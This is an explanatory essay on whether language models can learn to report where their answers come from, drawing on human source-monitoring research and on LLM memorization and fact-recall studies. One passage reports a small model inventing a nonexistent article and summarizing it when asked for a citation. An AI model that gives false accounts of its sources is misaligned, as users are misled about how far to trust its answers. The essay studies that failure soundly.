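# Can language models be trained to monitor the source of their own claims?

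## What source monitoring is, and how the question carries over to language models

In psychology, source monitoring means judging where remembered or stated content came from. Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives the examples of deciding whether a story about a space invasion came from a tabloid or a news magazine, and whether one took one's medication or only thought about taking it. Psychologists call the judgment reality monitoring when the choice is between something that came from outside and something the person generated, such as an inference or a daydream. Mistakes can be harmless, like telling a joke to the friend who told it first, or serious, like taking a dream of abuse for a memory of a real event.

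Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produce statements whose origin nobody can see. An answer may rest on what the model learned in training, on a document the user pasted in, on reasoning, or on very little. Knowing which would help the user decide how far to trust the answer. The user can ask the model for a source report, its own statement of where the answer came from, but the report helps only if it tracks the real source.

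### How people work out where a memory came from

The theory started with reality monitoring, in a 1981 paper by the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye. *Memory confusions for real and imagined completions of symmetrical visual patterns* (Finke, Johnson and Shyi, 1988) restates its first claim, that people typically do not encode the source directly when a memory forms. They identify it afterwards from the memory's characteristics: its sensory detail, its setting in place and time, its meaning, and traces of the mental work that produced it, which the theory calls cognitive operations. Memories of perceived events tend to be richer in sensory detail and setting, while memories of imagined events tend to carry more traces of mental work.

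Johnson, Foley and Leach (1988), in *The consequences for memory of imagining in another person's voice*, point out that memories of perceived and imagined events differ only on average, so people will misattribute some of them, and more often when the two kinds are more alike. A vivid daydream, for example, can be mistaken for something seen. The less effort a person spends generating an image, the fewer traces of mental work it leaves, and the harder it is to tell from something seen. Finke and colleagues found support for this with half-drawn shapes that people completed in their heads, and they liken those completions to the inferences people make while listening to a story. When an inference comes automatically, a person has almost nothing to identify it as their own.

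Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, set out the wider framework that absorbed this account. It covers any pair of sources, two different speakers for instance, and emotion joins the list of clues. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, give a simple case: if a person's memory of a news story has sound in it and no pictures, they may conclude that they heard it on the radio. For reality monitoring they describe two ways the judgment might go. A person may compare the memory with earlier ones of the same kind, or may weigh its features against each other. The weighing is easy to write down. Let $f_i$ be how much of feature $i$ comes to mind, and $w_i$ how strongly the person takes that feature as a sign of perception (a negative number for traces of mental work). The person concludes that the thing really happened when

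$$\sum_i w_i f_i > c,$$

where $c$ is the amount of evidence they demand. This is a sketch, but it shows where errors can get in. A distracted person may never have stored the features, someone may give vividness too much weight, and someone in a hurry may set $c$ too low.

Most of these judgments are quick and automatic, but sometimes people make them more slowly, by reasoning from other things they know. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, but rejects the memory after recalling that Frank was out of town that week. People are more likely to reason this way when a mistake would have serious consequences.

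Both kinds of judgment can rely on plausibility, which makes source reports harder to test. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of a reader who decides that a statement must have come from a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. The reader can do this without remembering reading it there, and will often be right. Garrison and colleagues describe a related "it had to be you" effect, in which people who believe they would remember making something up take the lack of any such memory as a sign that it came from someone else. A correct source report therefore does not show that the person remembered the source, because they may have inferred it from general knowledge. Johnson and Mitchell treat it as a basic tenet that the same processes produce accurate and inaccurate attributions.

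The framework is mostly about memories of events, but the claim about missing labels extends to beliefs. According to *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance*, people seem to acquire most of their beliefs without source labels and work out the source later if anyone asks. Often the right answer isn't obvious. Someone who expects rain after watching a forecast could credit the map they saw, the presenter they heard or the conclusion they drew, and none of these is exactly wrong.

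### What a language model is, and what researchers can read in it

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in a text and returns a probability for each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. What it returns depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train the model, developers run it on an enormous body of text, compare its prediction at each point with the token that actually comes next, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. The quantity that training pushes down is

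$$L = -\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

averaged over the whole body of text, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. Further rounds of training, on sample conversations and on rewards for good answers, turn the text predictor into an assistant. After that the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. What the model learned in training and holds in its weights is its stored knowledge; papers usually say "parametric knowledge".

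The other possible source of an answer is the context, which is the text the model has received or written in the current conversation. It consists of the question, any pasted documents or search results, and the model's earlier replies and written reasoning.

A language model combines stored knowledge with context in its activations. To predict the next token, the model turns each token of the context into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the weights to revise every list based on the others. The activations are the numbers computed along the way. Unlike the weights, which are the same for every question, they change with every word. Anything that affects the next token has to pass through the activations, so if reading an answer and recalling it are different computations, the activations are the place to look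 for the difference.

A probe is the usual tool for looking. Researchers collect activations from many answers whose source they already know and fit a simple classifier to them, commonly of the form

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are fitted numbers, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Then they test it on answers it has not met. This is the same weighted sum as in the sketch of human judgment above, with a difference that is easy to overlook: the researcher chooses the weights of the probe. When a probe succeeds, the activations contain evidence about the source. Whether the model itself ever weighs that evidence is a separate matter. The probe may also have latched on to something that merely travels with the source. If all the recalled answers in an experiment concern famous people and all the guesses concern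 obscure ones, a probe for fame will look like a probe for recall.

Papers commonly score probes by AUROC (also written AUC), the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe for recall gives three recalled answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three guesses the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The recalled answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a recalled answer and a guess (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC needs no cut-off score, which makes it convenient for comparing methods, but it does not give the error rate of a probe that has to flag individual answers. That rate depends on the cut-off and on how common guesses are.

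### One sentence, four sources

Suppose little has been published about a chemist named Marta Lindqvist. A user asks a language model where she was born, and it answers, "Marta Lindqvist was born in Uppsala." The model could have arrived at this answer in at least four ways.

- The training text included a short biography that named Uppsala, and the weights came to hold the fact. This is recall: producing content that training stored as such.
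- The user had pasted in her obituary, and the model copied the city from the context.
- No text ever gave her birthplace, but the model had learned that her father taught at Uppsala University for thirty years and that she went to school in the town. It put the answer together from those facts, which is reconstruction.
- The model had learned nothing about her at all. A Swedish surname and the word "chemist" were enough to make an old university town a likely continuation. This is a guess.

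*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is named after one version of the problem, in which a document in the context was also part of the training text. An answer may agree with the document without depending on it, because the weights alone could have produced the same words. Comparing the output with the document therefore cannot show which source the model used.

The four histories also have no sharp boundaries between them. The obituary might have made the model more likely to state a fact that the weights held only weakly. The line between recall and reconstruction is blurry even in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* describes the prevailing view that remembering normally generates new content and does not simply replay a record. A model likewise computes every answer afresh. The cases differ in what the answer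 depended on, meaning what would have had to be different for the model to name another city. Researchers need some independent evidence of that before they can mark a source report right or wrong.

### Truth, confidence and sincerity

Knowing the source of a claim is different from knowing whether the claim is true. Suppose the obituary is wrong and Lindqvist really came from Gävle. If the model repeats "Uppsala" and attributes it to the obituary, the claim is false but the source report is accurate. A lucky guess that the model presents as a memory is a true claim with a false source report.

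A model's confidence in a claim is also distinct from the claim's source. Suppose the model had learned that Lindqvist was born in the Academic Hospital and, from some unrelated text, that the Academic Hospital is in Uppsala. It could reasonably be 99% confident that she was born in Uppsala, but "I recall that she was born in Uppsala" would misdescribe what is still an inference. Human memory shows a related gap. *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring* (Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann, 2024) summarizes the source monitoring framework as holding that people need less complete information to recognize something they have met before than to place where they met it. A system could therefore be well calibrated, right on 90% of the answers to which it assigns 90% probability, and still be very poor at identifying where those answers came from.

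Sincerity is the slipperiest of the three. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, asked Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, to describe detritivores (animals that feed on dead matter), and then to give a citation for its description. It named an article that does not exist and went on to summarize it. They call this source amnesia. It is a plain case of false attribution, a source report that names a source the answer did not depend on. But nothing in the exchange suggests a lie. The nearer human parallel is confabulation, in which a patient produces false memories with no intention to deceive. To call a model's source report insincere, one would need evidence that something inside the model distinguished the true source and that the report went against it. (One exchange with an old, small model illustrates the category and is no guide to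 how often current models do this. A request for a citation also invites a plausible-looking reference, whether or not there is one to give.)

### Where the analogy is weak

A person learns a fact on a particular occasion, for example in a certain room, from a certain speaker, while it was raining. Source monitoring relies on those details, and a model has no counterpart to them, because the chemist's biography and a novel set in Uppsala both reached it as tokens, with no speaker or room attached. The closest human match for a model's stored fact is probably general knowledge. Most adults know that Oslo is in Norway, but few could say who told them. Johnson and Mitchell note that when a memory lacks details of who, when and where, people may attribute it to inference, general knowledge or belief. By default, all of a model's stored knowledge lacks those details.

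Ordinary training also doesn't require the model to keep track of the source. $L$ rewards predicting the right next token and has no term for which document the token came from. Training on the biography adjusts the same weights as training on everything else. Text often names its own sources, so a model can learn that a certain claim appears in a certain encyclopedia. But that is just another learned fact, and the model could state it about a claim it had learned elsewhere.

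Recent work on people hints that this default might be changeable. In *Dissociable effects of schema congruency on item recognition and source memory* (Yacoby, Greve and colleagues, 2026), 138 students looked at objects placed in scenes and rated each one as expected or surprising. When asked later which rating they had given, the students did best on the objects they had found most expected or most surprising. Yacoby and colleagues suggest that the students had tagged the events while studying them and could sometimes recall the tag. If so, the rule that memories carry no labels has exceptions. However, the task made the students produce a label by pressing a button to rate every object, so the result is weak evidence about what people do unprompted. It does fit the idea that a label can form when the learning task calls for one, and developers decide what a model's learning task is.

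For text in its context, however, a model has an advantage over people, who cannot reread a past conversation in their heads. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) applied reality monitoring to models by treating words the user supplied as perceived and words the model produced as imagined. They observe that in their easiest condition, the model's own word was still in the context when the source question came, so the model could look it up instead of inferring its source. A model's success at telling the user's words from its own may therefore reveal little about how well it can identify the source of stored knowledge, for which it has no transcript of the learning to consult.

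### Three questions that evidence can answer

The question "Can training make a language model monitor its sources?" is too broad to test because it combines three questions that could have different answers.

Probes can provide evidence about whether a model's activations differ between recalling Lindqvist's birthplace and guessing it. If the activations were the same, the model could base a source report only on how plausible the claim seemed, like the newspaper reader. Training would then have to create a difference before the model could report it.

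A probe cannot show whether the model uses the difference when it reports a source, however high the probe's AUROC. Yu and colleagues, whose own detector reads activations, say that it does not certify which source an individual answer used. Even a perfect detector would leave open whether the model's own source reports rely on the same information. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change the activations or remove the document, then check whether the source report changes too.

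To find out whether training can make the report accurate, researchers need answers whose source they know, a way to reward correct reports, and a test in which the plausible source of an answer differs from the actual one. A model that has learned to say "I recalled this" about famous people and "I guessed" about obscure ones would do well on most questions without monitoring the source of its answers. The test therefore has to include cases such as a famous chemist whose birthplace the model pieced together and an obscure one whose birthplace it had stored.

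## Experiments on people who mistake inference for memory

Psychologists have run tests of this kind on people for decades. They lead people to infer something that nobody showed or told them, and later ask whether they remember it. The experimenter controls what people see and hear during the study, and so can be fairly sure of the true source.

In 1973, Johnson, Bransford and Solomon tested whether people mistake inference for memory, using short stories that implied details without stating them. In one story, John is fixing a birdhouse and pounding a nail. Many people later thought they recognized a sentence in which he used a hammer, although the story never mentions one. Another group got a version in which John was looking for the nail, and they made the mistake much less often. So people inferred the hammer from the pounding, and this inference is so routine that they hardly notice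 making it.

People can also mistake imagination for memory. *Monitoring sources of event memories* (Ünal, Pinto et al., 2016) describes a 1984 experiment in which people reported tracing the outline of a drawing when they had only imagined tracing it. In a 1992 experiment, people reported seeing photographs of scenes that they had only read about.

### Remembering a word that nobody said

In *Creating False Memories*, Roediger and McDermott (1995) got very large errors of this kind from lists of words, even though a list has no story to fill in. They revived a neglected 1959 experiment by James Deese, and psychologists now call the method the Deese-Roediger-McDermott procedure. Each list consists of words that people associate with one missing word, such as "bed", "tired" and "pillow" for "sleep".

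In the first experiment, 36 students heard six lists of 12 words. After each list, they wrote down the words they remembered, with instructions not to guess. They recalled 65% of the words they had heard, and they wrote down the missing word for 40% of the lists. Other wrong words turned up on only 14% of the lists, so wild guessing doesn't explain this. The students then rated words on a scale from "sure it was new" to "sure it was old".

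| Type of word | Judged old | Sure it was old | Sure it was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard on a list | 86% | 75% | 5% |
| Missing word | 84% | 58% | 8% |
| Weakly related, not heard | 21% | near 0 | 44% |
| Unrelated, not heard | 2% | near 0 | 80% |

Confidence differs slightly between the first two rows, but more than half the time the students were still sure they had heard the missing word.

A second experiment, with 30 students and lists of 15 words, examined what these errors feel like. For each word they recognized, the students said whether they remembered hearing it, with details such as the speaker's voice or the word before it, or simply knew it had been on the list. For lists they had already tried to recall, they claimed to remember hearing 72% of the missing words they recognized, the same rate as for words they had heard. So the details people use as evidence that an event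 happened can also be false.

Trying to recall a list made things worse. Without that step, the students claimed to remember hearing only 53% of the missing words they recognized, against 63% for real ones. Perhaps a student who has written down "sleep" now has a real memory of the word, and mistakes the writing for the hearing. (The instructions were to judge only the recording, but that may be hard to do.)

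When the students wrote down the missing word, it came in the last fifth of their answers 63% of the time and in the first fifth only 2% of the time. They could have used this as a clue that the word was false, though it is weaker evidence than it looks because they had instructions to start with the last few words they heard. On the later test, they still accepted the false word about as often as the real ones.

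Roediger and McDermott suggest that the missing word comes to mind while people listen, and that they later mistake the thought for something they heard. Alakbarova and Ball (2021) describe how the test itself might contribute by reactivating the associations that the list set up. On either account, the error is a failure of reality monitoring.

### Asking where a memory came from

If people can store the evidence and still misjudge the source, asking them directly about the source might help. Lindsay and Johnson tested this in 1989 on the misinformation effect, in which people who read a misleading description of a scene later report its false details as part of the scene. Some people took an ordinary yes/no recognition test. Others took a source test, which asked whether each item had appeared only in the picture, only in the text, in both or in neither. The misleading text caused errors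 on the yes/no test but not on the source test.

*Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* reports the same pattern in 128 older people. In both experiments people must have stored enough information to tell picture from text, but they could answer the yes/no question without using that information, because an item can feel familiar enough for a "yes" whatever its source. One limit of the 1989 result, which Nuest (1993) points out in *And That's the Way It Was?*, is that people read the misleading text immediately after seeing the scene, whereas real eyewitnesses may testify years later.

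Other changes to the test can help. Abeles (1999) had 48 people read a description and then look at the photograph it described. False details in the description caused errors when the test items were words, but not when they were pictures. Abeles argues that a picture helps people retrieve their memory of the photograph. If so, some apparent failures of judgment are failures to retrieve the right memory. In *Foreign Language Reduces False Memories by Increasing Memory Monitoring*, Grant, Pan and colleagues found that bilinguals had fewer false memories when using a foreign language, which they attribute to more careful checking.

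### Training children to keep sources apart

Thierry and Spence (2002), in *Source-Monitoring Training Facilitates Preschoolers' Eyewitness Memory Performance*, tested whether practice helps children tell the sources of their memories apart. Thirty-six children aged three and four watched "Mrs. Science" perform experiments live and similar ones on video. Three or four days later, 16 of them got source training based on a puppet's live and filmed shows. An experimenter asked whether the puppet had done each thing in real life or on TV, corrected mistakes, and taught the children to spot trick questions that named the wrong source. The other 20 children learned to spot trick questions about things the puppet had never done.

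Then all the children answered questions about Mrs. Science. On yes/no questions about the source, the trained children were right 68% of the time and the others 41%, which was not reliably different from chance. The trained children also did better on straightforward open questions (84% against 57%), mostly because they mixed up the live and filmed events less often. But training made no difference when a question contained a false assumption. For example, the children were asked how big the fish were that Mrs. Science picked up with her magnet, although the fish and the magnet belonged to different shows. Children in both groups caught the error only about a quarter of the time.

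The training came days after the children had seen Mrs. Science, so it can't have changed what they stored about her. It was also short, since most of the children needed about one practice question before they could answer four trick questions in a row. Thierry and Spence conclude that young children can monitor sources but don't do so unprompted. Thierry, Spence and Memon (2001) had earlier found similar evidence in *Before Misinformation is Encountered*. They asked three- and four-year-olds for the source of each event without correcting their answers. These children's free recall was then 88% accurate, compared with 67% for children who had only said whether each event happened. The two groups had recognized the events about equally well.

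Thierry and Spence trained only 16 children, so their 2002 result needs support, and the other evidence is mixed. Poole and Lindsay (2002), in *Reducing Child Witnesses' False Reports of Misinformation from Parents*, gave source training to children aged three to eight whose parents had described events that never happened. The training reduced false reports among children aged seven and eight, but not among younger children. Differences in training may partly explain the different results, because Thierry and Spence trained each child until they met a standard and had children practise rejecting false sources.

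Comparing possible sources directly may also help people identify the right one. Earhart and Roberts (2014), in *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring*, tested 263 children on science activities they had either done or heard about in a story. Children aged four to six judged sources more accurately when they considered both possibilities together than when they took them one at a time. The method made no difference for children aged seven and eight, perhaps because older children already compare the sources themselves.

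### A lifetime of marking the source

Turkish speakers get far more practice at marking the source of their claims than any experiment could give. To say that Ali played, they have to choose between the verb ending *-dı*, which indicates that they witnessed the event, and *-mış*, which indicates that they heard about it or inferred it. English speakers can add "I saw" or "apparently", but usually don't. If this practice made people better at judging where their knowledge came from, Turkish speakers should be better at it than English speakers.

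Ünal and colleagues tested this with photographs. People saw the aftermath of an event, such as a woman next to a floating bubble, and on a later test saw a photograph of the event itself, the woman blowing bubbles. In the first memory experiment, with 48 speakers of each language, people wrongly said they had seen the photograph of the event 36% of the time. In the second, with 50 speakers of each and clearer instructions, they did so 34% of the time. The two language groups were equally accurate in both experiments, so obligatory marking did not reduce errors.

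Much of the error comes from the inference people make when they see an aftermath, rather than from the similarity of the two photographs. The researchers tested this by reversing the usual order, showing 20 more English speakers the action first and testing them on the aftermath. These people were right 82% of the time, compared with 68% for the usual order. Similarity should have hurt both orders equally.

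Asking for the source didn't help either. People who chose between "seen", "inferred" and "neither" did no better than people who chose between "seen" and "not seen", and in the first memory experiment they did worse on inferences that were close to seeing (59% correct against 72%). This doesn't necessarily contradict Lindsay and Johnson, because the materials were very different. In the 1989 experiment, one source was a picture and the other was a text that conflicted with it. Here both sources were visual, and the inference was correct. Asking about the source can only make people look for a difference between the sources, and these sources differed much less.

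Turkish speakers made the same mistake when choosing verb endings. When they described the photographs with no memory test involved, they used the witnessed ending for 36% of the events they had only inferred. They did this most with events like the bubbles, where the aftermath makes the action obvious, and English speakers were similarly split over whether they had seen or inferred those events. Ünal (2020), reviewing research in this area, argues that these grammatical categories build on concepts of knowledge sources that speakers of different languages share. That would explain why the marking doesn't help, because speakers have to judge the source before they choose an ending, and they use the same cues as everyone else. Requiring a source label on every statement therefore doesn't make the labels more accurate.

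In a rival study, *Does obligatory linguistic marking of source of evidence affect source memory?*, Tosun, Vaid and Geraci (2013) had people read sentences in firsthand and secondhand forms. Turkish speakers were worse at recognizing the secondhand sentences than the firsthand ones, and tended to remember them as firsthand, while English speakers did equally well on both. Ünal and colleagues object that the English speakers only had to notice an extra word such as "allegedly", whereas the Turkish speakers had to remember which of two endings they had read. Tosun and colleagues also tested memory for other people's sources rather than the participants' own. Neither their study nor Ünal and colleagues' found an advantage for Turkish speakers.

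### When the checking fails altogether

Confabulating patients make larger errors. A patient who has spent weeks in hospital may say, and believe, that they were at the office yesterday. One explanation is that these patients fail to check what comes to mind. Everyone occasionally retrieves something irrelevant or false, but healthy people usually reject it. Earhart and Roberts note that adults with frontal lobe damage share many of young children's difficulties with identifying sources.

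The rival account places the fault earlier, in the search. Before anything comes to mind, a person has to specify what they are looking for. If the patient searches for "a typical day" instead of "yesterday", the office is a reasonable result, and it may pass a check because it is a real memory of some other day. Dodson and Schacter (2002) distinguish causes of false memory that operate during retrieval from those that operate earlier, when people store an event. Careful checking cannot recover details that a person never stored.

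*Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010) tested how patients check memories, using statements that supplied the content and so left little to search for. One statement had Moses taking the animals onto the Ark, which healthy people often accept even though they know it was Noah. The wrong answers in the statements ranged from close substitutes for the right one to unrelated ones. Patients with and without confabulation both had more trouble than healthy people with close substitutes, but only the confabulators accepted unrelated ones unusually often. This favours a failure of checking, though the search may also be faulty, particularly for memories of a patient's own life. The task also didn't test whether patients knew where facts came from, only whether they could tell if the facts were true.

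### Where errors should concentrate

A system that infers sources from cues should make most of its errors when reconstructed content resembles recalled content. Deese's 1959 data fit this pattern closely. He had a separate group of people say what each list word made them think of. The more often a list's words prompted the word missing from it, the more often people falsely remembered that word, with a correlation of 0.87. The list for "butterfly", whose words seldom brought "butterfly" to mind, produced no false memories of it. Likewise, in a 1991 study that Thierry and Spence describe, four-year-olds were worse than older children and adults at remembering which of two similar women had told a story, but just as good when the storytellers were a man and a woman.

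For the chemist Marta Lindqvist, this means the riskiest answer is the one a model infers from her father's job and her school. Several strongly related facts point to Uppsala, so the model may produce that answer as readily as a stored one. A guess from her surname has less support and should be easier to identify as a guess.

The prediction holds only if the system judges by such cues. If it called every answer about a famous person a memory, its errors would depend on fame instead, and would be just as common for answers that were nothing like recall. Researchers can therefore learn how a system judges sources from which answers it misattributes, as well as from how many.

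## How researchers establish where a model's answer came from

Unlike psychologists, who can give people word lists to learn, researchers who study language models usually have no control over what a model has learned. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's weights do not link back to its training text by default, and that major developers keep the origins of that text secret. Researchers therefore have to work out which answers a model recalled before they can test its reports of where its answers came from.

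Labeling mistakes affect everything that relies on the labels. Suppose researchers label an answer "recalled" whenever it is correct, which is the easiest rule to apply. A probe trained on these labels will detect correct answers, including lucky guesses, and a model trained on them will learn to say "I recall this" when its answer is probably right. Both could do very well on a test labeled the same way, so the mistake would be hard to notice.

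### Matching the training text

A model's ability to continue a passage word for word is one sign that it has memorized the passage. Under a common definition, researchers give the model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and count the passage as memorized if the model produces the next 32 exactly.

This counts too much, because some text is predictable. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of a model that completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". The sentence may well be in the training text, but John Doe is also a stock placeholder name, so the model might have written it anyway. They count a continuation $s$ of an opening $p$ as memorized only if

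$$P(s \mid p) > m \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} > n,$$

where $P(s)$ is the average probability of the continuation after openings drawn at random from the training text, and $m$ and $n$ are thresholds that the researcher chooses. A continuation that is likely after almost any opening fails the second condition. In the largest models they tested from two open families, Llama and OPT, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that pass the usual definition fail this one.

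Word-for-word matching also misses some of the training text behind factual answers. A model can learn a birthplace from a sentence it cannot reproduce, then state it in words that appear nowhere in the training text. Finding the sentences that mention a fact is hard too. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, note that a text search for the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, tends to miss passages that call it "Buffalo" or "the team". They labelled such phrases in English Wikipedia with what they refer to and trained models of up to one billion weights on the text, so they can trace mentions of a team or person to particular training steps. This shows when a model could have learned a fact, but not whether a given answer depended on those mentions.

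### Leaving a document out

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, tested directly whether a model's predictions depend on a document, by training models with and without it. The counterfactual memorization of a document $x$ is

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}[M(x) \mid \text{trained with } x] - \mathbb{E}[M(x) \mid \text{trained without } x],$$

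where $M(x)$ is the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly. To estimate it, they trained 400 models on each of three collections of text. Each model got a random quarter of about two million documents, so any given document was in the training text of about 100 models and missing from that of the other 300. One news item in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that the models that had trained on it predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens. Two nearly identical articles about stock options scored less than 0.04, because a model that had missed one of them could learn the wording from others like it.

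Of all the labelling methods, this one comes closest to measuring what a source report claims, but it works poorly for facts that many documents state. Leaving out any one document that says Oslo is in Norway changes nothing, so the score is near zero even though every model has learned the fact. Researchers would have to find and leave out every document that states it. The method also requires training hundreds of copies of a model. These models had about 112 million weights each, but Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has a trillion, and training hundreds of copies at that size isn't feasible.

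Tiwari and colleagues' test takes much less computation because it needs only the finished model. They compared it with the counterfactual score on 50 phrases, retraining a small GPT-2 model once without each phrase. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, which is high enough to be useful but leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

Training data attribution means tracing an output to the training examples behind it. Zhang and colleagues measure how leaving out one document changes a model's predictions on a different text. Influence functions estimate such effects without retraining by calculating how each example would shift the model's weights, but Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found these estimates fragile and said they require a lot of computation. Even a perfect estimate would not show which documents state a claim. For example, the documents with the most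 influence on "Marta Lindqvist was born in Uppsala" might be documents about Swedish universities that never mention her.

### Planting facts, and choosing questions that need memory

Researchers can also supply the facts themselves, as the psychologists did. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) used language models to write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that do not exist. They further trained nine open models, the largest with about eight billion weights, on these articles and then asked the models questions about them. They also wrote decoys, which keep an article's topic and much of its wording but remove or change the facts that answer the questions.

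Because the articles were invented, the researchers knew the source for each question and used it to grade methods that search for the document behind an answer. The best ordinary text search put a correct document in its top ten results 37% of the time, averaged over the models and over plain and disguised questions. A ranking system that the researchers trained for this task did so 52% of the time. A search that fails this often when the correct document is certainly in the collection is a poor basis for labelling answers about real facts.

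Planted facts also have drawbacks. Researchers concentrated these articles at the very end of training, so the models may store them differently from facts scattered through trillions of words. A model can also guess a correct answer, such as that an invented chemist with a Swedish name is Swedish, though researchers can check for this by asking a copy of the model that never trained on the articles. But planting lets researchers control the order in which a model learns facts, so they can test for traces of when it learned them.

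*Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) identifies memorized answers without planting anything in the training data. It uses 814 idioms that a model is unlikely to complete correctly except from memory. "Crying over spilt" could continue with any liquid, so a model that writes "milk" has almost certainly memorized the phrase. "It's raining cats and" is unsuitable because "dogs" is easy to guess from "cats". One could do the same for facts by asking only about birthplaces that nobody would guess.

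The study found that memorized completions rise to the top of the model's predictions in the early layers and gain most of their probability in the last few. This pattern might partly reflect confidence or correctness, because the non-memorized examples were idioms the model got wrong and ordinary passages from Wikipedia.

### Two taxonomies

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* that even word-for-word memorization covers several different things. They used simple rules to sort the passages that Pythia, a family of open models, can continue exactly for 32 tokens.

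- Recitation covers passages with at least six duplicates in the training text, such as software licences and Bible verses. They chose six because that is where the model's uncertainty best separates memorized passages from others.
- Reconstruction covers passages that follow a pattern with one logical continuation. Their rules detect two such patterns, repetition ("Go Go Go") and counting ("23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2").
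- Recollection covers everything else, which means passages that are rare and fit neither pattern.

Recitation makes up most of the memorized text at every model size. Recollection grows fastest, from 4.5% of memorized text in the smallest model (70 million weights) to 11.3% in the largest (12 billion), while reconstruction barely increases. Three separate formulas, one for each of these categories, were better than a single formula at predicting which passages a model would memorize.

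These rules describe the passage rather than what the model did with it, and their "reconstruction" category is much narrower than piecing together a birthplace from related facts. The category is also incomplete, because much of the code classified as recollection follows templates that the rules don't detect.

In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) use three tests to sort answers to factual prompts into four categories. This sorting is closer to what a source report requires.

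| Category | Does it complete a fact? | Is it confident? | Is it free of shortcuts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | No | – | – |
| Guesswork | Yes | No | – |
| Heuristic recall | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exact recall | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An answer counts as confident if it is among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings of the question. Shortcuts include guessing a person's nationality from their name, repeating a word from the subject, and giving whatever answer usually follows that form of question. An answer counts as exact recall only if it is also correct and its subject has enough Wikipedia page views that the model has probably memorized the fact.

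They then looked at 1,209 facts that earlier researchers had treated as known to GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, because it completed them correctly. They judged that 510 of these answers probably relied on heuristics, and that 365 concerned facts probably too obscure for the model to have memorized. The filters can only show that a shortcut was available, not that the model used it. A model might remember where a Korean politician lives and also be able to guess it from the name, but an answer with two possible sources is still hard to label.

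### How a model recalls a fact

Those 1,209 facts matter because the standard account of fact recall rests on them. It comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, who studied GPT-2 and GPT-J (1.5 and 6 billion weights), using only prompts that the models completed correctly. Both are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP part, which works on each token separately. Both add to the token's list of numbers:

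$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell},$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the list after layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ is what attention adds and $m^{\ell}$ is what the MLP adds.

Geva and colleagues tested what a prediction depends on by blocking the last token of the prompt from receiving information from chosen earlier tokens and measuring how much the probability of the answer fell. Other researchers have since used the same method to sort false answers by whether they depend on the subject. For a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", Geva and colleagues found that the model produces the answer in three steps.

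1. The early layers fill in the subject. At the last token of "Beats Music", the MLP parts add many things that the model associates with the company. When Geva and colleagues switched off the early MLP parts in GPT-2, the share of subject-related words among that token's 50 strongest associations fell by about 88%.
2. The relation, "is owned by", passes to the last token of the prompt. Blocking this lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%.
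3. Attention in the middle and upper layers picks out "Apple" from the subject's associations and carries it to the last token. Blocking this lowered the probability by up to 60%. Before this step, the right answer ranked only about thousandth on average among the words that the subject token suggested, so this step does real selecting.

They observed the picking-out directly in about 70% of the predictions, so the account does not cover every case.

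Saynova and colleagues repeated the blocking experiment on their own categories. Blocking the subject lowered the probability by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesses and 7% for generic text, and had almost no effect on heuristic recall. Their results supported the second step less strongly. Information from outside the subject mattered more for guesses than for exact recall, which suggests that the original results average over both.

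They also showed that such averages can easily mislead. In a related experiment, they corrupted the subject's activations and looked for where restoring them recovered the answer. The effect of restoring them peaked clearly in the middle layers at the subject's last token only for answers that came from exact recall. But a mixture in which just a third of the answers came from exact recall showed the same peak, so researchers who saw only the mixture would have drawn a conclusion that fits a minority of the answers.

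Using the results of that experiment, a small classifier identified the correct category out of four 72% to 78% of the time, where chance is 25%. This is encouraging for reading sources from activations, but the heuristic examples all concern invented people, while the exact-recall examples concern real, well-known subjects. The classifier may therefore partly be detecting whether a subject is well known.

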